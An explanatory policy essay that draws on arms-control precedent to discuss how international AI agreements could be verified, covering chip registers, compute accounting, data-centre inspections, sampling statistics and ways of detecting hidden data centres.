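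Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. This would avoid many inspections, but governments could respond to a violation only after the harm had happened.

### Too little monitoring and too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating only partly explains why states keep paying for arms races when an agreement could leave both sides better off. Enough monitoring would expose cheating, so the harder problem is that monitoring can also reveal a state's vulnerabilities. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

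For an arms control agreement to work, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the monitored state won't try it, but it must not reveal so much that the other state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

Suppose that country A wants to monitor a limit on AI training in country B, and that more access gives A's inspectors a higher chance, *p*, of detecting a violation. Take some invented numbers:

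1. B gains 60 if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses 40 if A catches it. On average, cheating brings B 60 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p*, or 60 − 100*p*. B has no reason to cheat once *p* reaches 0.6.
2. Access also helps A to steal models or plan an attack. If A can gain 50 × *p* this way, and keeping the agreement is worth 20 to A, then A will keep it only while *p* is 0.4 or less.
3. A needs at least a 60 percent chance of catching B, but B can't safely allow more than 40 percent. No level of monitoring satisfies both.

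| | Minimum *p* to deter B | Maximum *p* that is safe for B | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| Inspections reveal half as much | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Same inspections, but undetected cheating is worth 360 | 0.9 | 0.8 | No |

Coe and Vaynman's full model runs over many rounds and includes the cost of cheating and the chance that it succeeds before anyone notices. Surprisingly, in this model an agreement is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing that A could exploit, however tempting it is to cheat. This makes technical methods that show whether a state is complying, and reveal nothing else, especially valuable for AI.

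The last row may be the closest to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to evade checks, because the benefits of breaking an agreement could look very large. If so, inspections that were good enough for missiles may be too weak for AI.

#### Does the trade-off explain real cases?

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had agents in the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq blocked inspectors from his palaces and security services. The United States took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but Iraq had none left and had suspended its programmes by 1996.

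Iraq shows that a state can have good reasons to refuse inspections even when it isn't cheating. Coe and Vaynman think that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003, but that is too confident, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might not have been satisfied by proof that he had disarmed.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited warships without inspectors, because warships took years to build and spies could see them in the dockyard. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

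In the INF Treaty negotiations in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and almost anywhere, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty's narrower rules allowed some violations to go unseen but were much safer for both sides. An AI agreement would probably need a similar compromise, with close monitoring of a few sites and some tolerance for what happens elsewhere.

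Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. That could help with data centres, but the CIA's infiltration of the UN teams in Iraq gives governments good reason to worry about who the inspectors really work for.

### Scoring 31 agreements

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) tested at the Uppsala event whether states check the most dangerous weapons most closely. In *Trust but Quantify*, they scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive the verification was.

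The score combines six factors. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2.0. Whether inspections are automatic, rather than ones a state can delay or refuse, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover each have a weight of 1.5. Inspectors' independence and provisions for national technical means have lower weights.

| Agreement | Score |
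|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than agreements on low-risk ones. But START I and the Biological Weapons Convention, which both deal with weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, scored almost 40 points apart. Open Skies, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, scored above the high-risk average.

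Wan and colleagues think politics explains these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. In the US–Soviet treaties, both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks, a condition the researchers call political symmetry. Treaties with many members tend to have weaker checks, even on equally dangerous weapons.

The Iran deal doesn't fit this explanation well. It has the fourth-highest score, but Iran accepted limits and inspections that the other parties did not. The trade-off explains the deal better, because Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have identified targets for an attack. An article in War on the Rocks also lists the need for parity and symmetry among the assumptions that limit thinking about arms control. Vaynman's recent work puts more weight on domestic politics. According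 to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), her book argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make agreements between rivals possible.

The scores call for some caution because they depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose. Giving little weight to independent inspectors favours treaties in which two rivals inspect each other. Wan and colleagues published a tool that lets readers change the weights, and they say the link between danger and verification is still not clear-cut when all six count equally. The scores also measure what a treaty provides for, which can differ from how well it works, as with the INF Treaty, which came third but collapsed.

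For AI, they recommend reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events, because deep access to models and training data would be much harder to get. This is realistic, but they also found that depth of access is one of the two features that matter most. An AI agreement without deep access would look more like the weaker treaties in their table.

### Private owners and fast change

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies lead its development and it is changing much faster. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out both differences in 2023, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) discusses them.

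Private ownership has mixed effects on inspections. Coe and Vaynman would expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites that play no part in national security, because there are fewer military secrets to find. But companies also have trade secrets to protect. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing theirs, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Chemical companies pushed for limits on inspections too, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention kept an intrusive system. Industry opposition is therefore a serious obstacle, but negotiators can sometimes bargain with the companies. The advantage of civilian sites also shrinks as AI companies take on defence work, which Anthropic and others already do.

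The speed of AI progress is probably the harder problem. The INF talks began in 1980 and produced a treaty in 1987, when the missiles under negotiation were still worth banning. Seven years is a very long time in AI, so a limit based on today's models could be useless before governments ratified it. A limit on compute would last longer, but negotiators would have to keep lowering it as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

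Fast progress also makes cheating more attractive. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring has to be better when a violator would benefit sooner. A secret battleship took years to build, but a developer could use a secretly trained AI model as soon as it was ready.

### Baker's more hopeful comparison

Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), published the same year that Vaynman and Volpe described the dead zone. He studied nonproliferation treaties, US–Russian limits and nuclear test bans, and found that the strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failures, though nobody can count violations that stayed secret.

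He then asked whether AI verification would be harder than what states had already managed. He considered only large-scale training on specialised chips, with monitoring mechanisms in the chips themselves, and compared three main difficulties:

- **Secrecy.** States would have to disclose where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Inspection methods would also have to protect data and software.
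- **Cost.** By his rough estimate, inspections would cost no more than those that states accept for nuclear nonproliferation, as long as the rules covered only compute-intensive work in data centres. The chip mechanisms would need more research to become affordable.
- **Lack of precedent.** Every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. Governments could start with limited checks on AI and expand them later.

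Baker argued that enough preparation would reduce each difficulty to a level that some nuclear agreement had overcome. *Dual Use Deception* is more pessimistic, largely because Vaynman and Volpe assume that inspectors would have to look inside AI systems to find out what they are for. Baker wanted to check how developers had trained a model, and the chips might be able to record this without revealing the model itself. If that technology works, AI may not belong in the dead zone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) later built on his comparison and proposed six layers of verification.

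Baker's approach works best for simple rules, such as a limit on the compute used in training. One of his own examples is a more demanding rule that would require developers to stop training when a model became too good at cyberattacks. Chips might prove that a developer ran the required test, but not that the test was any good. Fujimoto and Benz note that treaty inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, while no comparable measurement reveals in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

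Baker acknowledged that states would probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a low priority at the time. But his account of nuclear verification also shows the risk of starting with weak checks, since governments greatly strengthened inspections only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb despite them.

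## Declarations and accounting: from fissile material to chips

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq mostly checked that the nuclear material the government had declared was there. Nuclear safeguards still depend on this kind of accounting, and recent proposals for AI treaties would apply it to chips.

The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium because weapon-usable material is the hardest part of a bomb to get. Baker adds that both are unusually easy to track, since they are fairly rare and give off radiation. AI chips don't give off radiation that inspectors could detect, but training a frontier model takes thousands of them.

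### How nuclear accounting works

Accounting at a nuclear plant has four steps:

1. The state declares the plant's design and how much nuclear material it holds. The operator keeps a ledger in which every batch has its own number.
2. About once a year, the operator takes stock by counting, weighing and sampling what is on site. Inspectors independently check some of the results.
3. The operator works out the material balance, which compares the stock that the ledger predicts with the stock that is really there.
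4. If the gap is too big to be measurement error, inspectors look for the cause.

The gap is called material unaccounted for:

*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and measures 517 kg at the end. It should have 520 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. This figure is negative if the plant seems to have gained material.

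The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) treats countable items differently from loose material. For items such as sealed fuel assemblies, there should be no gap between the recorded and physical inventory, and any gap is a problem to investigate. For powders and liquids, the agency expects a gap because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the inside of equipment.

The IAEA judges the size of a loss by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Inspectors also need to find a loss quickly, because the IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, and plutonium oxide in one to three weeks.

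### A bomb's worth of measurement error

Reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract the plutonium, are the hardest places to keep these accounts. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. At that rate it would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to a figure from Japan's electricity companies reported by the American campaign group SRS Watch (2023). One significant quantity is about 0.12 percent of that annual output.

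The IAEA expects an error of about 1 percent in a reprocessing plant's plutonium balance. This leads to a startling result:

1. One percent of 6.6 tonnes is 66 kg. This is a standard deviation, so even if nobody took anything, the gap would be larger than 66 kg in about one year out of three.
2. To keep false alarms down to 5 percent, inspectors can raise the alarm only when the gap reaches 1.645 standard deviations, or 109 kg.
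3. To have a 95 percent chance of setting off that alarm, a real loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. That makes 217 kg, enough for 27 bombs.

A loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, barely more often than no loss at all.

Lyman (2005) recounts in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kg. That result implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes.

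The IAEA's advisers wanted a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. According to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014), the agency conceded that it couldn't achieve this and adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments could detect. An AI inspectorate would also be tempted to set its standard by what it can measure.

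These figures assume one balance a year and no other safeguards, so they don't mean that a thief could steal 200 kg undetected. The IAEA also uses seals and cameras, though Kuperman and colleagues point out that these can't cover all of a reprocessing plant's pipes, valves and tanks. More frequent balances would help a lot, since less plutonium passes through between them. By the same formula, a weekly balance could detect a loss of about 4 kg, ignoring errors in measuring what is still in the pipes. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week.

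Investigations can take years. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the gap between recorded and measured plutonium had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator thought the missing plutonium was dust stuck inside its equipment, but the instrument for measuring the dust had an error of about 15 percent, which was more than enough plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by November 1996 it had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg.

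Accounting worked somewhat better at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant where a pipe leaked about 190 kg of plutonium into a closed part of the building. The accounting staff noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, before the safety systems gave any warning, but Lyman points out that the leak had begun eight months earlier. A state that had taken the plutonium would have had plenty of time to use it.

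### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare. Checking correctness is mostly accounting, while checking completeness means searching for things nobody has written down.

Iraq's secret weapons programme, discovered in 1991, ran alongside declared facilities that inspectors were visiting. The IAEA's members responded with the Model Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare more of their nuclear industry. The IAEA still gets some of its leads on hidden sites from national intelligence agencies, which share them voluntarily.

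South Africa posed a different problem in the 1990s. It had given up its nuclear weapons, and inspectors had to establish that it had declared everything it had ever made. According to Mayhew and colleagues, they could do this by reconstructing the programme's history, because South Africa let them go anywhere at any time. Few governments are likely to offer that much access to their data centres.

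A chip register would start with the same problem as South Africa's nuclear declaration, because companies have been buying AI chips for years without a register. If an owner leaves chips out of the opening inventory, every later balance can add up and still omit them.

### A register for chips

Two of the most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit whose researchers borrowed from arms control. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose locating existing chips through owners' reports and physical inspections, and then tracking them. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers can also spread one training run over several buildings, so the size of any one building may reveal little.

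Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn this into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It has three kinds of record:

- A register of chips would begin with the existing stock and add new chips as they leave the factory.
- Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
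- Developers would need approval for any training run above 10²² operations, and the treaty would ban new runs above 10²⁴. An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of this kind, though it is much higher and doesn't ban anything. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations.

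Chips suit this system in several ways. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so an inspector can count them without having to estimate how much material is left as dust in pipes. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors can compare the owners' records with the manufacturers'. The IAEA similarly matches one state's reported exports against another's reported imports. Chip accounting could also start at the factory, whereas full nuclear safeguards start only after uranium has been mined and purified.

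Here is a year's balance for an imaginary company:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 |
| Received | +20,000 |
| Retired | −3,000 |
| Expected closing stock | 117,000 |
| Counted | 116,400 |
| Unaccounted for | 600 |

The 600 missing chips are about 0.5 percent of the expected stock. A gap of that size would be well within normal error for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, but the gap for chips should be zero, so inspectors would want an explanation for each one. They could use serial numbers to identify which chips are missing. The cause might be a missed rack, a batch away for repair, bad paperwork or theft.

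### What 600 chips could do

If each chip does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for an H100 during training, 600 chips do 2.4×10¹⁷ a second. They would need about 42 million seconds, or some 480 days, to reach 10²⁵ operations, assuming they all run together without interruption.

| Chips | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |
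| 600 | 12 hours | 48 days | 480 days |
| 3,600 | 2 hours | 8 days | 80 days |

Whether 600 missing chips matter therefore depends on the rule. Under the EU's threshold, inspectors would have more than a year to find them. Under the draft treaty, whoever had the chips could pass the limit for banned training in seven weeks. The table also shows why small groups of chips are exempt, since 16 of them would take five years to reach that limit.

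The last row shows the case where the 3,000 "retired" chips are also still running somewhere. A false retirement is more dangerous than a missing chip because it leaves no gap in the balance. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes the nuclear equivalent, in which operators overstate what they have shipped or thrown away. Under IAEA rules, material leaves safeguards only in certain cases, such as when it has been used up or can't practicably be recovered. A chip register would need a similar rule, with inspectors watching the chips being destroyed or tracking them to their next owner.

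With 3,600 chips, a developer could reach 10²⁵ operations in 80 days and return the chips before the next annual count. The IAEA has a similar concern about nuclear material, and its list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection. More frequent counts and same-day counts at several sites would help. Unlike a plutonium plant, a data centre doesn't have to stop work and clean its pipes before a count.

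### Counting chips does not count their work

A balance shows where chips are but not how they are being used. Uranium has to leave a civilian plant, or be processed further there, before it can become part of a bomb, whereas a chip can train a banned model without leaving its rack.

A chip is more like a reactor than like uranium because it can be misused without going missing. A state can produce plutonium by putting undeclared uranium into a declared reactor. To catch this, the IAEA compares a reactor's operating records, including the power it has produced, with its fuel accounts. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar method for data centres, which they call "compute accounting". The operator would record what its chips have been doing, let others verify the record, and show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

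This is hard because even a large training run can use a small share of a company's chip time. The company in the example has 116,400 chips, which can provide about a billion chip-hours a year. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 0.7 percent of the total. A run of 10²⁴ takes only 0.07 percent, which is smaller than the share that one bomb's worth of plutonium represents at Rokkasho. Chip accounting therefore has the same problem as accounting at the reprocessing plant. If the records explained 98 percent of the company's chip time, the remaining 2 percent would be enough for almost three runs of 10²⁵ operations.

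Stealing chip time is still harder than these numbers suggest, because a large training run normally needs many chips working together over fast connections, and scattered spare hours are much less useful. But Scher and Thiergart expect better methods of distributed training to make scattered chips more useful, and they think inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres. Since the operator writes the records, inspectors would also need some proof of what the chips had computed.

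### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for about one bomb, and using the bomb destroys the material. A chip, by contrast, can train one banned model and start on another the next day. It also stays useful for years, so its owner can sell it to a buyer in a country outside the agreement. Inspectors would therefore have to treat a missing chip as a continuing risk until they found it or it became obsolete.

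Scher and colleagues want export controls to keep new chips from leaving the monitored system, and they would search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. The search should work better for large groups of chips than for small ones, because six hundred chips don't need a huge building or their own power station, and anyone hiding them could split them up.

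#### A moving threshold

The IAEA has used 8 kg as its significant quantity of plutonium for decades, because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. No equivalent number exists for compute, because better algorithms and data keep weakening any fixed limit. If developers learned to train a given model with a tenth of the compute, the 600 missing chips could train it in 48 days instead of 480.

A compute threshold can quickly become outdated. Scher and colleagues describe two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, as near the frontier at the time of writing, and estimate that their training took about 4×10²⁴ and 5×10²⁴ operations respectively. Both figures are at or below half the EU's threshold.

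Their first remedy is to set the limits low and let the treaty's members change them later. Low limits buy time, but they also bring more developers and smaller data centres under supervision, which means more work for inspectors and probably more opposition. Lowering a limit would also be hard once companies had built businesses just beneath it.

The second remedy is to restrict research that would make training more efficient or help people evade the checks. The draft treaty would use interviews and whistleblowers to help enforce this. Restricting research addresses the cause of the problem, but inspectors would lose the main advantage of accounting, which is having something to count. A researcher can keep a better algorithm in a notebook, and there is no initial inventory of ideas. Many governments that would agree to count chips would refuse to police their scientists' research.

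#### Running a finished model

A chip register is best at limiting training, because developers need the most compute at once for training. Running the finished model takes far less. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each word fragment in the training text, while running the model takes about two per parameter for each fragment it writes.

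Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments of text therefore takes 9×10²⁴ operations. Generating an answer of 1,000 fragments takes 2×10¹⁴ operations, or half a second on one of the chips in the example. In practice the user would need a few chips to fit the model into memory, but that is still well under the 16 that the draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring.

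Serving millions of people still takes many chips, so a chip register could limit how widely someone uses a model. It would do little to stop a small group that wanted to run one copy for a cyberattack. Some models also give better answers when given more computing time, which makes training compute a poorer guide to what they can do. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may need to cover running models as well as training them.

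They suggest guarding the model itself, with security strong enough to keep the file inside a data centre and close monitoring of everything that happens there. This would apply safeguards to a file, but the material balance doesn't work for files, because it relies on the fact that plutonium that leaves one place must turn up in another. If someone copies a model, the original is still there, so nothing is missing.

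The method also comes too late for models that developers have already published. Anyone could download DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B and run it privately. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so its limits would mainly affect what developers train next.

#### Starting before the data centres are finished

Safeguards for a large nuclear plant can take years to plan, as they did at Rokkasho. Talks with the IAEA on how to safeguard the plant began in 1988, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, a paper written partly by staff of its operator. There was no model for a plant that large, and a group of several countries spent four years working out recommendations. Kuperman and colleagues discuss a proposal to design new nuclear plants around their safeguards from the start, which they say depends on better instruments, lower costs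 and some answer to companies' worries about trade secrets.

Data centres could benefit from the same approach. Including serial-number checks, secure logs and controlled loading doors in the plans is presumably cheaper than adding them to a finished building full of customers' work. But companies are building data centres much faster than Japan built Rokkasho, and every year without a register adds to the chips that inspectors would later have to find.

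## Inspections and remote monitoring of data centres

After companies declare their chips, someone has to check the declarations. Arms control treaties have used three kinds of inspector, and the choice among them affects how inspectors monitor a site and how easily the other side can dismiss their findings.

### Three kinds of inspector

The simplest arrangement is for the parties to inspect each other, as American and Soviet officers did under the INF Treaty. A treaty can also create a new organisation with its own staff, such as the OPCW, which has about 100 inspectors. Or it can give the job to an existing body, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the IAEA, which had opened 13 years earlier.

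Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted how often treaties used each arrangement, based on 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time and inspectors from a new or existing institution 4.9 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4 percent of the time.

Much of the reason is practical, since two countries need only two inspection teams, but 20 countries all inspecting each other would create 380 pairings of inspector and host. A neutral secretariat avoids this, and a government accused of cheating will find it harder to call the secretariat's findings political.

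Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The IAEA has cameras and seals in declared plants, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's organisation has a network of 337 facilities to detect nuclear explosions.

These figures show what negotiators chose, which may not be what worked best. Several of the 99 mechanisms can come from a single detailed treaty, so they aren't 99 independent decisions. Some of the difference in remote monitoring is probably due to what the treaties cover, since nobody can post inspectors everywhere a state might test a bomb.

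For a multilateral AI treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate organised like the OPCW, rather than giving the IAEA the extra work, and a monitoring network like the one for the nuclear test ban. The test-ban network is a slightly awkward model because states built it for a treaty that has never entered into force. If the United States and China made a bilateral agreement instead, the same figures would support having American and Chinese officials visit each other's data centres.

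### Inside the building

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give a detailed procedure for a data-centre inspection. They wrote it for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces controls on chip exports, but most of it would also suit a treaty. Baker adds ways to look for hidden chips, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how to check a single chip. Put together, a visit would go roughly like this:

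1. The operator sends the inspectors a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks, delivery records, and the names and credentials of the staff who will meet them.
2. The inspectors arrive, preferably at short notice and on a randomly chosen date, and check that the people at the door are the ones on the list.
3. They count the chips in the server rooms and search the rooms that supposedly have none. Some of the team watch the exits, so that nobody can move chips out of a room before the inspectors reach it.
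4. They choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips.
5. For each one, they compare the serial number, which is often burned into the chip and also readable by software. They then look for physical tampering, especially with the parts that record what the chip has been doing.
6. They take photographs marked with the time and place, and write a report that lists the chips they checked, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and what should happen next.

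The first two steps conflict a little, because asking for documents warns the operator that a visit is coming. A treaty could solve this by requiring operators to keep their lists up to date. Inspectors would then have the paperwork before they picked a site, as they did under the INF Treaty.

A criminal case shows why the tamper check is necessary. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection.

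An inspector who read only the labels would have approved those servers. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether equipment works and to examine the labels closely. Switching on a chip and authenticating it with its secret cryptographic key is a stronger check but takes longer, so they would use serial numbers for screening and the key for confirmation.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which add destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, aren't feasible yet.

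Access also depends on who is being inspected. A company that buys American chips has a reason to let inspectors in, because it may want to buy more. A rival government that makes its own chips has less to lose by refusing. Both would worry about what else inspectors might see.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't examine every chip in a large data centre, but they don't have to. If a fraction *f* of the chips have been altered and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

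*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

The term *(1 − f)* is the chance that one randomly chosen chip is unaltered, and *(1 − f)ⁿ* is the chance that all *n* chips checked are unaltered. If 1 percent of the chips are altered, an inspector who checks 300 has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, of finding at least one altered chip.

| Share of chips altered | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
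| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |

The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Sampling is therefore very efficient at detecting large-scale cheating but poor at detecting small-scale cheating. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on malicious circuits hidden in chips, gives an extreme case. If one chip in a batch of 10,000 has such a circuit, inspectors have to test 99 percent of the batch to be 99 percent sure of finding it.

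A large training run needs thousands of chips, so inspectors can look for violations by checking a sample. Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, out of 2.5 billion usable chips worldwide. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting it, inspectors would need to check between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. By his estimate, the IAEA already checks about 140,000 inventory items and 25,000 seals a year. The world's current stock of frontier AI chips is closer to 20 million, so about 4,650 checks would be enough to detect a violation involving 10,000 altered chips.

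The formula assumes inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they miss half, 300 checks give a 78 percent chance of success instead of 95.

The more serious limit is that inspectors can only sample from the chips they know about. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips, uses them all within the rules, and runs another 10,000 in an undeclared warehouse. The fraction *f* is zero at the declared site, so inspectors could check every chip there and find nothing wrong.

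### Monitoring between visits

Cameras can monitor a site between inspections. The IAEA puts its cameras in containers that show whether anyone has opened them, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests cameras for data centres too, mainly to show that declared chips don't leave.

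AI has made video easier to fake, and Avellar and Grunewald worry that an operator could replace a live feed with a synthetic one showing a compliant building. They suggest placing each camera in view of another and adding laser scanners that detect movement, so that a cheating operator would have to fool several systems at once. For sites without fixed cameras, an inspector could direct a staff member around the building by video and make unexpected requests, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

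Another option is for inspectors to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. A chip smuggled abroad would probably arrive late or not at all. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so occasionally removing a few more shouldn't disrupt them much.

The cheapest method checks a chip's location by measuring how long it takes to answer a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network of these servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version of this method.

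A slow reply proves much less, because the operator may have sent it by an indirect route. The method also can't locate chips that are in a crate or switched off, and anyone who takes over the servers can fake the timings. Under a treaty, China would be very unlikely to accept readings from servers that Nvidia ran, so the parties would need to build a network that both sides trusted.

### Sites that nobody declared

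A government looking for a hidden data centre has to start from clues outside the building, and large data centres produce many. A single H100 chip uses about 700 watts, and Scher and colleagues compare the power use of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city. Almost all of that power turns into heat, so the site has a distinctive thermal signature and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see.

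Smaller sites are much harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how the clues weaken as a site shrinks. The last column below is based on the chip speed from the earlier register example and the draft superintelligence treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ operations, above which it would ban new training runs.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | Cooling | Can satellites find it? | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
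|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital | Unreliably | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No | 290 days |

The cooling towers on a 10 MW data centre stand out because few ordinary buildings that small, about 2,000 square metres, have any. But a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size.

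The middle row shows a problem for the draft treaty. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in a month, and satellites might never identify it.

#### Clues other than satellite images

Electricity records can help identify data centres, which use nearly the same amount of power day and night, unlike offices. But smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified also use power this steadily. In these records, a 0.1 MW data centre looks like any of millions of mid-sized businesses. An operator can also avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors visit any site with unexplained power use. They also say that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments might share it more readily.

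Signals intelligence is of limited use because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the building. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even when it is underground, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for finding one.

Sales records can show who bought chips and the equipment to run a data centre. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Most of these may belong to small firms that nobody has looked into, but a million chips would be enough for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

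The remaining source of evidence is people who know about the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence more weight than satellite images, which it treats as a supplement. It acknowledges that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A large data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk, but a container of chips might need only a few people.

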